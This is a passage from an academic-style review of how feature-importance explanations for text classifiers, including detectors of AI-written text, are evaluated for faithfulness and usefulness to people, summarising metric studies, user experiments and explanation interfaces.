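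This worry hardly affects the arithmetic above, but it matters for neural networks. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a word: deleting it, replacing its internal representation with zeros, replacing it with a mask symbol, hiding it from the network's attention, and replacing it with words that another language model suggests, then averaging the results.

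They also trained the classifier on both complete texts and texts with missing words, so that reduced texts would be familiar to it. The supplement to their paper gives results for short sentences from film reviews, where they could try every possible explanation to find the best score. The figures are in percentage points of probability.

| | Ordinary classifier | Classifier also trained on reduced texts |
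|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, LIME | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Sufficiency, best possible | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| Comprehensiveness, LIME | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| Comprehensiveness, best possible | 56.3 | 49.3 |

All the scores, including the best possible ones, are worse for the second classifier. So the same LIME procedure can look more or less faithful depending on how the classifier learned to handle gaps. LIME's distance from the best possible score hardly changes, at about 3 to 4 points. The extra training lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It is a good remedy for a developer who can choose how to train the classifier, but it cannot fix an evaluation of a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier.

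A similar objection applies to the "remove and retrain" test that Sarpong and Commey describe. The test masks the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random masking. If the original classifier relies only on "Hong", the new model can learn to use "Kong" instead, so accuracy stays the same and a correct explanation fails the test.

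Dugan and colleagues avoided broken sentences by having a language model rewrite the text, but this accidentally changed other features. Another solution is to compare only real documents. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define "consistency" as the probability that another document with the same explanation gets the same predicted class. They define "sufficiency" as the probability that a document gets that class if the explanation applies to it, whether or not its own explanation is the same. For example, if "contains a zebra" explains why a program labeled one photograph "savannah", then other photographs with zebras should get that label too, even if their own explanations mention a baobab tree.

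Consistency is a good test of truncation. Suppose another essay has the same five strong features as the running example but only twenty of the small ones. Its logit is −1.0 + 3.1 − 1.2 = +0.9, so the verdict is "AI". A top-five display would be identical for the two essays, although their verdicts differ. The complete list of contributions is consistent because its sum and the constant bias determine the class.

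Two documents rarely have identical lists of 65 numbers, so there may be nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that such comparisons cannot verify an unknown system's faithfulness unless many inputs share an explanation. Measured faithfulness also depends on the collection of documents, so a detector tested on school essays needs a new test for news articles.

### Repairing the scores

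*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found that AOPC scores depend heavily on the model, even when the explanations are perfect. Take two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0. Removing the features one by one, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Both explanations are exact, but the second gets a better score because its model puts most of its weight on one feature.

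The difference is large enough to hide mistakes. An explanation of the second model that wrongly ranked the feature with weight 0.2 first would score 0.775, still higher than the perfect explanation of the first model.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits come from trying different orders of removal. Both perfect explanations now score 1, and the mistaken one scores 0.77. For a linear logit, sorting the contributions gives both limits. For a neural network, an exact search has to try every order, so Edin and colleagues used an approximate search, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

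In tests by Edin and colleagues on short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent or poor depending on the model. Normalizing the scores often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On news articles, the rank correlation between the model rankings before and after normalizing was only 0.25 for comprehensiveness. Normalizing seldom changed which explanation method was best for a given model, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. The problem is therefore serious for the eleven published studies they found that compare such scores across models, but minor for anyone choosing between LIME and SHAP for one classifier.

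Zhao and Aletras address a different weakness. Ordinary comprehensiveness removes every named word completely, so two explanations that name "like" and "movie" get the same score even if they rank the two words differently. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and their "soft" version sets a random share of those numbers to zero. For comprehensiveness, the share is the word's importance score, so a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80 percent of its numbers. For sufficiency, the same word keeps about 80 percent.

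They judged the measures by how often each rated a real explanation above a random one. Soft removal raised this figure from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but both starting figures were well below the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. Ties may account for some of the low figures, because the formulas turn every negative result into zero and ties count as failures. The measures still disagreed. DeepLIFT, a method that traces credit back through a network, ranked first of five methods with soft comprehensiveness but fourth with ordinary comprehensiveness.

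Soft removal also lets an explanation get a perfect score on both tests by giving every word an importance of 1, because one test then removes everything and the other keeps everything. Comparing methods is fair only if their importance scores are on the same scale.

### Tests with a known answer

The white-box benchmarks avoid these difficulties by using models whose true contributions are known. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, take a similar approach with language models. They ask a model where the football club Newport County is based and give it a passage that falsely places the club in Ankara. The model's memory contains the answer "Newport", so if it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a faithful explanation should highlight that passage.

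Sun and colleagues tested four explanation methods on five language models. Two widely used methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention, did poorly in most settings. All four were less accurate on longer passages. When there were two passages, each method tended to favor one position regardless of which passage the model had used. The best method drew on research into which parts of a language model handle supplied text.

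This is stronger evidence than a deletion score, because the right answer does not depend on how the model's output changes when the text is damaged. The test can show that an explanation points to the wrong passage, but not that a value of +0.9 should have been +0.6. It is also hard to build a test with an equally clear right answer for a classifier that weighs hundreds of stylistic signs.

### What a good score can hide

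Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC depend only on which features an explanation names or how it orders them. Suppose a program displayed the detector's five strong contributions as +9, +0.7, +0.6, +0.5 and +0.4. The order is correct, so all three scores would be the same as for the true values, though a reader would think one feature had decided the classification. These measures can support a claim that the list contains the right features, but not that the numbers beside them are right. They also cannot show whether people understand the list, which requires simulatability tests.

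Checking the total does not fill the gap. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method with additive completeness passes such a check trivially, because it constructs its numbers to add up to the total. The false list that divides the detector's total equally among its features also passes. It passes the consistency test too, because two documents with the same false list have the same total and therefore the same verdict.

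Infidelity can show that the equal division is wrong, but only if you choose suitable changes to the input. If you remove one feature at a time, the equal division has an infidelity of 0.035, compared with zero for the true contributions. If you only test removing all the features at once, infidelity again checks just the total, and the equal division gets a perfect score.

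## Do people understand the classifier better when they see these explanations?

These explanations help people understand a classifier only in some respects. People who can see which words a classifier relies on get better at editing a text to change the classifier's output, but most experiments have not found that they get better at predicting its output on a new text. The main experiments on text date from 2018 to 2021, and several used neural networks that are small by current standards, though linear classifiers still work the same way.

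### Predicting the verdict

A classifier has high simulatability if a person can predict its output. In the basic test, forward simulation, people study some texts along with the classifier's outputs, then guess its output for other texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text and the classifier's output for it, then guess the output for a version with some words replaced.

A poorly designed test can make useless explanations look helpful. If people see the explanation while guessing the classifier's verdict, it may reveal the answer. For example, anyone who adds the invented detector's bias and 65 contributions will get its verdict right without learning anything about how it will judge the next essay. And if the classifier is usually right, people can score well by judging the text themselves.

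*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided both problems. Its participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The text classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, students studied 16 sentences with the classifier's labels, guessed its labels for new sentences, reviewed the first 16 with explanations added, and guessed again. The classifier was wrong on half of the sentences, so judging the sentiment themselves did not help students guess its labels.

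Before seeing explanations, the students were right 63 percent of the time on text, averaged over the forward and counterfactual tests. LIME, which listed five words with their weights, raised this by 1 percentage point, and the other four methods changed it by between −2 and +4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so the study could have missed a useful effect. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 points, give or take 9, for a classifier that predicted people's income from a table of personal details. Such a table has the same columns for everyone, which may make it easier to apply lessons from one case to the next.

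One of the failures was due to LIME's explanation rather than the students. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. LIME's explanation had a constant of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04. The students had to guess the verdict after "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". Based on LIME's numbers, the verdict should have stayed positive, but it changed to negative. The students had various explanations to help them, but guessed correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts.

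### Changing the verdict

If LIME's estimates were the only problem, exact weights from a linear classifier should help people predict its verdicts. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this and also asked people to change the verdicts. The classifiers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right about 60 percent of the time. One was a logistic regression on TF-IDF values (87.8 percent accurate), and the other was BERT, an early language model (89.8 percent accurate).

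The 173 participants, recruited online, formed seven groups of about 25. For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed the classifier's verdict, then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. For 20 of the reviews, some groups saw highlighted words while they edited, and the highlights changed as they typed. Nobody saw highlights for the other ten, which came after every second highlighted review and were used to measure what people had learned.

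Two of the BERT groups saw explanations from LIME or integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference text to the actual one. Two others saw the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other hotel reviews. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88 percent of those reviews. One of these two groups also saw a fixed list of the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class.

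The table gives the average fall in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points. The last column compares the reviews without highlights to those of the group that never saw an explanation, and gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Fall with highlights | Fall without highlights | Difference from no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | |
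| Logistic regression, its weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT, imitation's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT, imitation's weights and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

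(In the two rows without explanations, "with highlights" refers to the same 20 reviews, which these groups edited without any.)

No explanation made people significantly better at guessing verdicts, not even the exact weights of the logistic regression. But those weights helped people a lot with editing while they were visible. The group that saw them changed the verdict on 37 percent of the reviews, compared with 8 percent for the group that didn't. Once the highlights were gone, the advantage shrank to about 3 points of confidence. Arora and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, but the interval they print includes zero, so it is better treated as suggestive. The same goes for the gain from the imitation's weights alone. The only clear lasting gain came from combining the imitation's weights with the word list. Once the highlights were gone, people who had seen both changed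 BERT's verdict on 32 percent of the reviews, compared with 12 percent for the group that had seen no explanations.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a classifier's associations without understanding how it combines all its features. Editing a text to change its score requires only the associations. Someone who knows the invented detector's five strong features can lower any essay's score by removing them, but the same person would predict the wrong verdict for the essay in the running example.

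### Local and global information

People learned more about BERT from a linear model than from LIME, even though the linear model disagrees with BERT on one review in eight. One likely reason is that the linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so people see the same information repeatedly. LIME fits a new model for each review, so a word's weight can change from one review to the next.

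Another likely reason is that the word list included words that were not in the review. A list of the strongest words can show people what to add as well as what to remove, whereas an explanation of one document, measured from a baseline of zero, can show only what to remove. When people edited without highlights, 18 percent of their insertions contained a word from the list they had seen earlier.

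The experiment can't show which reason matters more, because no group saw the word list alone or saw such a list for the logistic regression. A global list may also work unusually well for detecting fake hotel reviews. A logistic regression on single words is nearly as accurate as BERT on this task, so BERT's predictions may depend little on combinations of words. A list of strong words would be less useful for a classifier that treats "good" differently after "not".

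Still, the results suggest that local and global explanations are useful to different readers. A student needs the contributions to see what in her essay counted against her, while a teacher who wants to know how the detector will classify the next thirty essays would probably learn more from the weights.

### Reading highlighted words

People can often guess a classifier's verdict on a text when they see an explanation of that verdict. Nguyen (2018, *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*) showed online workers a document with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess the verdict of a small feedforward neural network. All the highlighted words supported the verdict. On film reviews, workers were right 52 percent of the time with random highlighted words and 85 to 87 percent with the three best explanation methods. On newsgroup messages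 about Christianity or atheism, the figures were 62 percent and 74 to 79 percent.

When Nguyen replaced two, four, six or eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones, the workers' accuracy on film reviews fell from 86 percent to 80, 76, 74 and 65 percent respectively. This shows that the workers used the highlighted words and that their accuracy depended on which words were highlighted. It does not show that they could have predicted the classifier's verdict on another review.

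Nguyen also compared the workers' accuracy with AOPC, the average drop in the classifier's score as the top words are deleted. The correlations were modest. On film reviews, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the classifier's prediction was positive or negative and whether it was correct. For one group of newsgroup messages, the correlation was −0.16, so workers tended to guess slightly less accurately when explanations had better AOPC scores.

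Some of the newsgroup explanations were faithful but confusing. For example, the network classified an email from the atheism group as Christian because of words like "thanks", "question" and "proofs". Most people would not guess that these words were more common in the Christian messages in the data, and the workers predicted "atheism". Nguyen suggests also showing the evidence against the predicted class, or how often each word occurs in each class.

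Color can show which verdict a highlighted word supports. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same collection of hotel reviews as Arora and colleagues, with 480 people in each of three experiments. Participants judged whether the reviews were genuine, rather than predicting the classifier's verdict. After a short tutorial, they were right about 60 percent of the time. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights in a linear support vector machine made no significant difference when all the highlights were blue. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent when words that pointed to a genuine review were green and words that pointed to a fake were red. Adding the classifier's verdict brought no further significant gain.

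That is well below the classifier's 86 percent accuracy. One reason may be that people saw which words counted as evidence but not why. In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had studied examples with highlighted words were confused about why those words suggested a genuine or fake review. Lai and colleagues think "Chicago" suggests a fake because people who only imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places, but a reader who isn't given that reason can only memorize the word.

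Lai and colleagues also found that highlights from the linear classifier helped people more than highlights from BERT, whether the BERT highlights came from LIME or from attention values. This agrees with the results for the linear imitation of BERT, but both studies used the same 1,600 reviews, so they don't show whether the finding holds for other kinds of text.

### How much should an explanation show?

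Two well-known studies seem to disagree. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) found that fuller explanations helped people understand a music recommender. But *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people had the most trouble predicting a model's output when they could see eight weights.

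In the music study, 17 people listened to songs chosen for them, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song. The system found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations' "soundness", meaning how truthful each part was, and their "completeness", meaning how much of the system they described. Completeness in this sense is closer to coverage than to additive completeness. By these definitions, a list of the five largest contributions is sound but incomplete.

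The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements. Three of the four best scores came from the group that saw the most sound and complete explanations. The group that saw sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores.

This is weak evidence against truncation, because each group had only four or five people. The fuller explanations also added other kinds of information, such as a flow chart of the whole process, the system's confidence, and more of the similar listeners, rather than more song features. For a text classifier, the study gives some support for explaining how the score is calculated, including the bias and the remainder, but little evidence on whether to list ten features or all 65.

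The other study was far larger, with 3,800 people in four experiments. Its model was a linear regression that predicted apartment prices in New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and people either saw its weights or did not. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that second comparison, but they found the same result in their first two experiments.

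Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this overvaluation less than people who did not. The difference nearly disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests the weights had distracted those who saw them.

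Distraction is probably a problem for text too, where a display may show dozens of features. The arithmetic would be less of a problem. To predict a price, people had to multiply eight weights by eight values and add up the results, but a list of contributions shows the results of the multiplication and can include the total. Readers would have to do the arithmetic themselves only for a new document.

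The experiment also doesn't show that hiding most of a classifier's features is better. The two-feature explanation was complete because the model used only those two features. No group saw only two of the weights from an eight-feature model, which would have resembled a top-k list. The result is a reason to build a classifier with fewer features if its accuracy doesn't suffer, as Dugan and colleagues did when they limited the number of active features in their detectors.

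So the two studies are compatible, because people did best with a full explanation and found it easier to use when the model was simple. The hard case is a classifier in which many features each contribute a little, and neither study tested a shortened explanation of one.

In Nguyen's experiments with the three best methods, highlighting 20 words instead of 10 lowered the average accuracy of people's guesses by 1 to 3 points on film reviews but raised it by 2 to 4 points on newsgroup messages. These differences are small, and Nguyen did not test whether they were due to chance. They are plausible, though, because a few words like "terrific" can show whether a review is positive, while the evidence for a topic is usually spread over more words.

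The kind of item also matters. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), people checked whether recommendations for imaginary aliens followed from a set of rules. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them down much more than repeated terms did. The task required logic rather than addition, but the result suggests that ten unfamiliar concepts from a sparse autoencoder may take longer to read than ten ordinary words.

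### Do readers know which explanations help them?

People's preferences among explanations are a poor guide to which ones help them understand the classifier, although asking for preferences would be much cheaper than running these experiments. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the classifier gave its verdict. On text, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, but had almost no effect on how accurately students predicted the classifier's verdicts. The ratings also did not predict which verdicts a student would get right, though the data could not rule out a weak relationship.

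Lai and colleagues found a similar gap between how useful people considered a tutorial and how accurate it made them. The tutorial that combined written guidelines with selected examples was called useful by about 90 percent of the people who received it, the highest share for any type, but this group was no more accurate than people who had seen ten random examples. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), which concerns explanations of a system's training data, also reports that people preferred summaries because they found them comfortable, and warns that an explanation can be easy to use without being adequate.

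These results matter for interpreting a recent comparison of word highlights with explanations in ordinary language. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first asked ten people how they recognize fake product reviews. The interviewees mentioned signs such as exaggerated emotion, awkward grammar and a lack of personal experience. ChatGPT 5.0 then classified reviews and explained its verdicts using such signs. The word highlights came from a separate neural classifier and were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output back through the network.

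In the main study, 166 people compared highlights with language explanations for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (language much better), the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. But these ratings were so closely related (satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99) that they amount to little more than one overall preference. Many people found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside each on why it was relevant.

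This strong preference is good evidence that highlighted words alone leave people dissatisfied. Nobody had to predict or change a classifier's verdict, so the preference isn't evidence that people understood either classifier better. The two explanations also came from different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

The item that asked which explanation made the AI's decision process more transparent has a further problem. Naveed and colleagues designed their prompt to follow readers' reasoning, and say it was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. People may therefore have given high marks for transparency to reasons that played no part in the verdict. Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful to the model. That may be enough for a shopper judging a review, but a student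 who disputes a detector's verdict needs the reasons that produced it.

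## What can fuller and interactive interfaces provide?

A fuller interface can show readers whether the listed features account for the classifier's decision, where the evidence is in the text, and what happens to the score when they change something. The simplest additions, such as a row for the remainder, need little testing because what they fix is clear from the arithmetic. Interactive tools could offer more, but few researchers have tested them on people, and some of those tests had only three or five participants.

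### The bias and the remainder

A list of the largest contributions usually omits two numbers that readers need to get from the list to the verdict. The first is the bias. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library that displays what classifiers have learned, shows why it matters. The tutorial's classifier is a logistic regression on word counts that sorts messages from four internet newsgroups. For a message about kidney stones, the library colors each word by its weight and adds a small table for each newsgroup. Two of the tables contain these numbers:

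| | Atheism | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| All highlighted words | +1.74 | +8.96 |
| Bias | −10.45 | −5.01 |
| Score | −8.71 | +3.95 |

Taken together, the words in the message count in favor of the atheism newsgroup. A reader needs the bias row to see why the classifier still gives that newsgroup practically no chance.

The display also has to show how the score becomes a probability, or readers will be confused when a negative score appears next to a high probability. In a later version of the same classifier, which uses sequences of letters, medicine has a score of −0.66 and a probability of 0.96. Both numbers are correct. The classifier consists of four yes-or-no classifiers, one per newsgroup, and scikit-learn divides each one's probability by the sum of all four. The medicine classifier's probability is only 0.34, but the other three add up to about 0.01.

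The second missing number is the remainder, which is the sum of the contributions left out of the list. ELI5 ends its tables of weights with rows such as "10174 more positive" and "25605 more negative", which count the omitted features but don't add them up. In the invented detector, a reader would learn from a row reading "60 more negative" that the list is incomplete, but not that the missing features add up to −3.6, which reverses the verdict. Dugan and colleagues print both the number of omitted features and their total in their examples. For a linear classifier, the total takes one subtraction to compute.

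### Evidence on both sides

A list of only the supporting features makes a close decision look like an easy one. ELI5 therefore lets a designer choose how many positive and how many negative features to show. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a website for detecting AI-written text that similarly shows the strongest features for "AI" and for "human" separately, each with its value and its contribution to the logit.

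The site's classifier combines 22 features with boosted trees. Fifteen measure style and readability, six measure how predictable the sentences are to a small language model, and one is the score of an existing neural detector. In the data used, that detector gave 27.6 percent of the human-written texts a score of at least 0.5. The full system wrongly flagged only 5.3 percent of the human-written texts in its test set. So for many human writers, evidence of human authorship from the other features prevents a false accusation, and a display that left it out would omit the main reason for the verdict.

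However, the two features with the largest average contributions are a predictability measure and the neural detector's score. Readers cannot check either by looking at the page. They can see that the evidence conflicts, but they have to trust the program about the most important evidence.

People do seem to benefit from knowing which class a word supports, as Lai and colleagues found with their two-color highlights.

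### Where a feature fires, and how often

A learned concept's description may be wrong or too broad, so readers need a way to compare it with the text. In the interface that Dugan and colleagues built for their detectors, a reader pastes in a text and gets a card for each of the features that point most strongly toward human or AI authorship. Each card shows the feature's description, the description's quality score, the feature's contribution, and the number of times the feature occurs in human-written and AI-written training texts. The interface also highlights the tokens on which each feature fires, with darker shading where it fires more strongly. Pointing at a card hides the highlights of all the other features.

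The strongest feature for the note about a newborn's blood tests was puzzlingly described as "declining personal questions". The highlights would have shown the reader that the feature fired on "Please note that".

The counts show whether a feature is more common in one class. In the peer review data, a feature for the word "see", used to refer readers elsewhere, occurs in 42,744 human reviews and 755 AI reviews, so a reader can understand why it counts as evidence for a human author. If a feature has a large contribution but occurs about equally often in both classes, it may be a suppressor. Raw counts work well only if the classes are about the same size. Otherwise the card should give percentages.

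In a detector that uses max pooling, a feature may fire on twenty tokens and the program will highlight all twenty, but only the strongest activation affects the score. The interface needs to explain this to human readers. Dugan and colleagues explained it to Gemini when they asked it to disguise AI-written texts, and their prompt also quoted the three passages where each feature fired most strongly.

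The interface also lets users set the minimum quality score for descriptions. Changing this setting changes which features the detector may use, so it can change the verdict as well as the explanation. A student could get opposite verdicts at 0.7 and 0.85, so an institution that relies on such a detector should fix the setting in advance. Dugan and colleagues tested their explanations with Gemini as the reader, so their results don't show how well people understand the cards.

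### Why does "problems" count as positive?

The sign of a word's contribution can look wrong even though the classifier is right. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied how to explain such words in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* They trained logistic regressions on Amazon reviews of five kinds of products and found that "problems" was evidence for a positive review, because people write "no more problems". "Fit" was evidence for a negative review, because customers expect a car part to fit and seldom mention it unless it doesn't.

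To automatically find words that might confuse readers of an explanation, one study used BART, a language model, to estimate which sentiment each word suggests, and looked for disagreements with the classifier. BART's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgments of 600 words, so a program can predict fairly well which words will confuse readers.

The main experiment had 300 participants in six groups of 50. Each person saw four puzzling words and, for each one, decided which sentiment it pointed to, described situations in which reviewers might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no help. The others had one or two of these tools:

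- **Examples:** 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contain the word.
- **Patterns:** up to five short phrases for each sentiment, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes", with three reviews for each phrase.
- **Distribution:** a pie chart of how many reviews with the word are positive and how many are negative.

Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time, the same as guessing. The table shows where each tool led to a statistically significant improvement. For the second column, people had to choose the right sentiment and also accept the word as strong evidence.

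| Tool | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart's success in the first column is unsurprising, since the chart nearly shows the answer. People who had only the chart could say which sentiment the word indicated, but they were no better than the unaided group at explaining why, and they did not find the tool more helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that people given only numbers may come to believe a classifier is doing the right thing without understanding what it is doing.

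The experiment couldn't test that danger directly. The classifier needed every word in the main experiment for its accuracy, so "yes" was always the correct answer to the question about strong evidence, and a tool that made people accept everything would have scored well. The column on valid situations is therefore the most convincing, and there short phrases do better than full reviews when a pie chart is also available.

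This takes little work to add to any classifier with word features. An interface could show the phrases only for the few words that a language model predicts users will find puzzling. The phrases might have helped the students who wondered why "Chicago" suggests a fake review.

### Editing the text

Readers can check an explanation by changing the text and running the classifier again. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial on the library's version of LIME, does this on the message about kidney stones with a nonlinear classifier. LIME highlights words including "kidney", "stones" and "medication". Deleting six highlighted words lowers the probability of medicine from 0.995 to 0.376, and Christianity becomes the most likely newsgroup. The test shows that the six words matter together, but not that LIME's number for any one of them is right.

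Editing can also expose a rule that the explanation misses. The tutorial includes an artificial classifier that outputs "medicine" if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and "atheism" otherwise. LIME finds the word but not the rule about length. Someone who deleted "medication" and then removed one letter at a time would see the output change each time.

To show the score after an edit, an interface has to rerun the classifier. A panel on the *NOTAI.AI* website instead lets readers select contributions, subtracts them from the logit, and converts the result to a probability. For the site's boosted trees, this can be badly wrong. In the "not good" example, the logit was −2.0 and "good" had a Shapley value of +0.25. Subtracting that value gives −2.25, but deleting the word raises the logit to −0.5. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues know this and display a warning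 next to the adjusted score. With a linear classifier, subtraction is correct for a change in one feature's value, but deleting words still requires a new run.

The main evidence that this kind of interaction helps comes from Arora and colleagues, whose participants edited reviews much more effectively while they could see the weights. For a detector of AI-written text, this benefit is also a risk, because a panel that helps honest students understand a false accusation will also help dishonest ones disguise an essay, just as fresh lists of features helped Gemini.

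### Correcting the classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, went further and let people change the weights. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It uses naive Bayes, which is linear in the log-odds of the two folders. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequencies in the two folders, and the bias is the logarithm of the ratio of the folders' sizes.

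For a selected message, EluciDebug shows the words that affected the prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence and a color for each folder. Below the words, a bar graph compares the folder sizes, and a final part shows how the evidence from words and folder sizes combines. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses. People can add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word more important. The program then updates its predictions and marks what has changed, and an undo button reverses any step.

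The design follows the principles that explanations should be sound and complete, in the same senses as in the music study, and should not overwhelm the reader. Kulesza and colleagues point out that an explanation of a model with 10,000 features is not complete if it mentions only ten. They avoided the conflict between completeness and overwhelming the reader by starting with a classifier that used only ten words, after finding that using more words, up to 50, made it no more accurate.

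In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes improving a classifier that had learned from ten messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only move messages into folders. Afterwards, everyone explained how a similar classifier would label 12 short messages. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52 percent higher than the other group's 10.4.

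About three quarters of that gain came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. But only the EluciDebug group had a chart of the classifier's important words during the test. The result shows that people can use such a chart to work out which words matter, but not that they learned more from the 30 minutes or remembered it.

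A row marked "bias" may need a sentence explaining what the number means. On the questions about folder size, the EluciDebug group averaged only 1.8 out of 8, against 0.6 for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people in both groups got none of these questions right. The EluciDebug group had seen the bias as a labeled bar graph in every explanation for half an hour, so a row with only a label will probably work no better.

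Correcting words was an efficient way to improve the classifier. Each action by the EluciDebug group raised the F1 score about twice as much as an action by the group without explanations, and the EluciDebug group's classifiers finished at 0.85, compared with 0.77. However, the group without explanations had labeled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 for the EluciDebug group. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on those messages using every word, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. People who can label many examples quickly may not need to adjust words at all.

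Corrections suit people sorting their own email, because they decide what the right answer is. A student should not be able to change the weights of a detector that judges her essay. For such classifiers, the developer makes the corrections. In the newsgroup tutorial, for example, the weights showed that the classifier relied on names and parts of email addresses, such as "mathew" and "keith" for atheism. Removing headers and footers lowered accuracy from 89.1 to 85.2 percent, but the lower figure probably better predicts how the classifier would do on messages from other people.

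### Exploring a whole model

An explanation of the prediction for one document can't show whether the classifier makes the same mistake on others. Several tools let people look for patterns across many documents, but there is little evidence that they help.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for developers. The paper demonstrates it on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, with a sparse autoencoder of 6,144 features. A developer can rank the features by how often a given error occurs when they fire, for example when the model labels science and technology articles as business. The tool shows snippets in which a feature fires and the predictions for those articles, and it has a box for testing the feature on new text.

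Five doctoral students tried SAEfarer for half an hour and liked it. They did notice that a snippet pasted into the test box didn't always make the feature fire as it had in the original article, because the surrounding text affects the model's activations. Most of them also wanted to see all the features that fire on one text, which is what a local explanation shows. Their feedback on the design was useful, but Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the model better.

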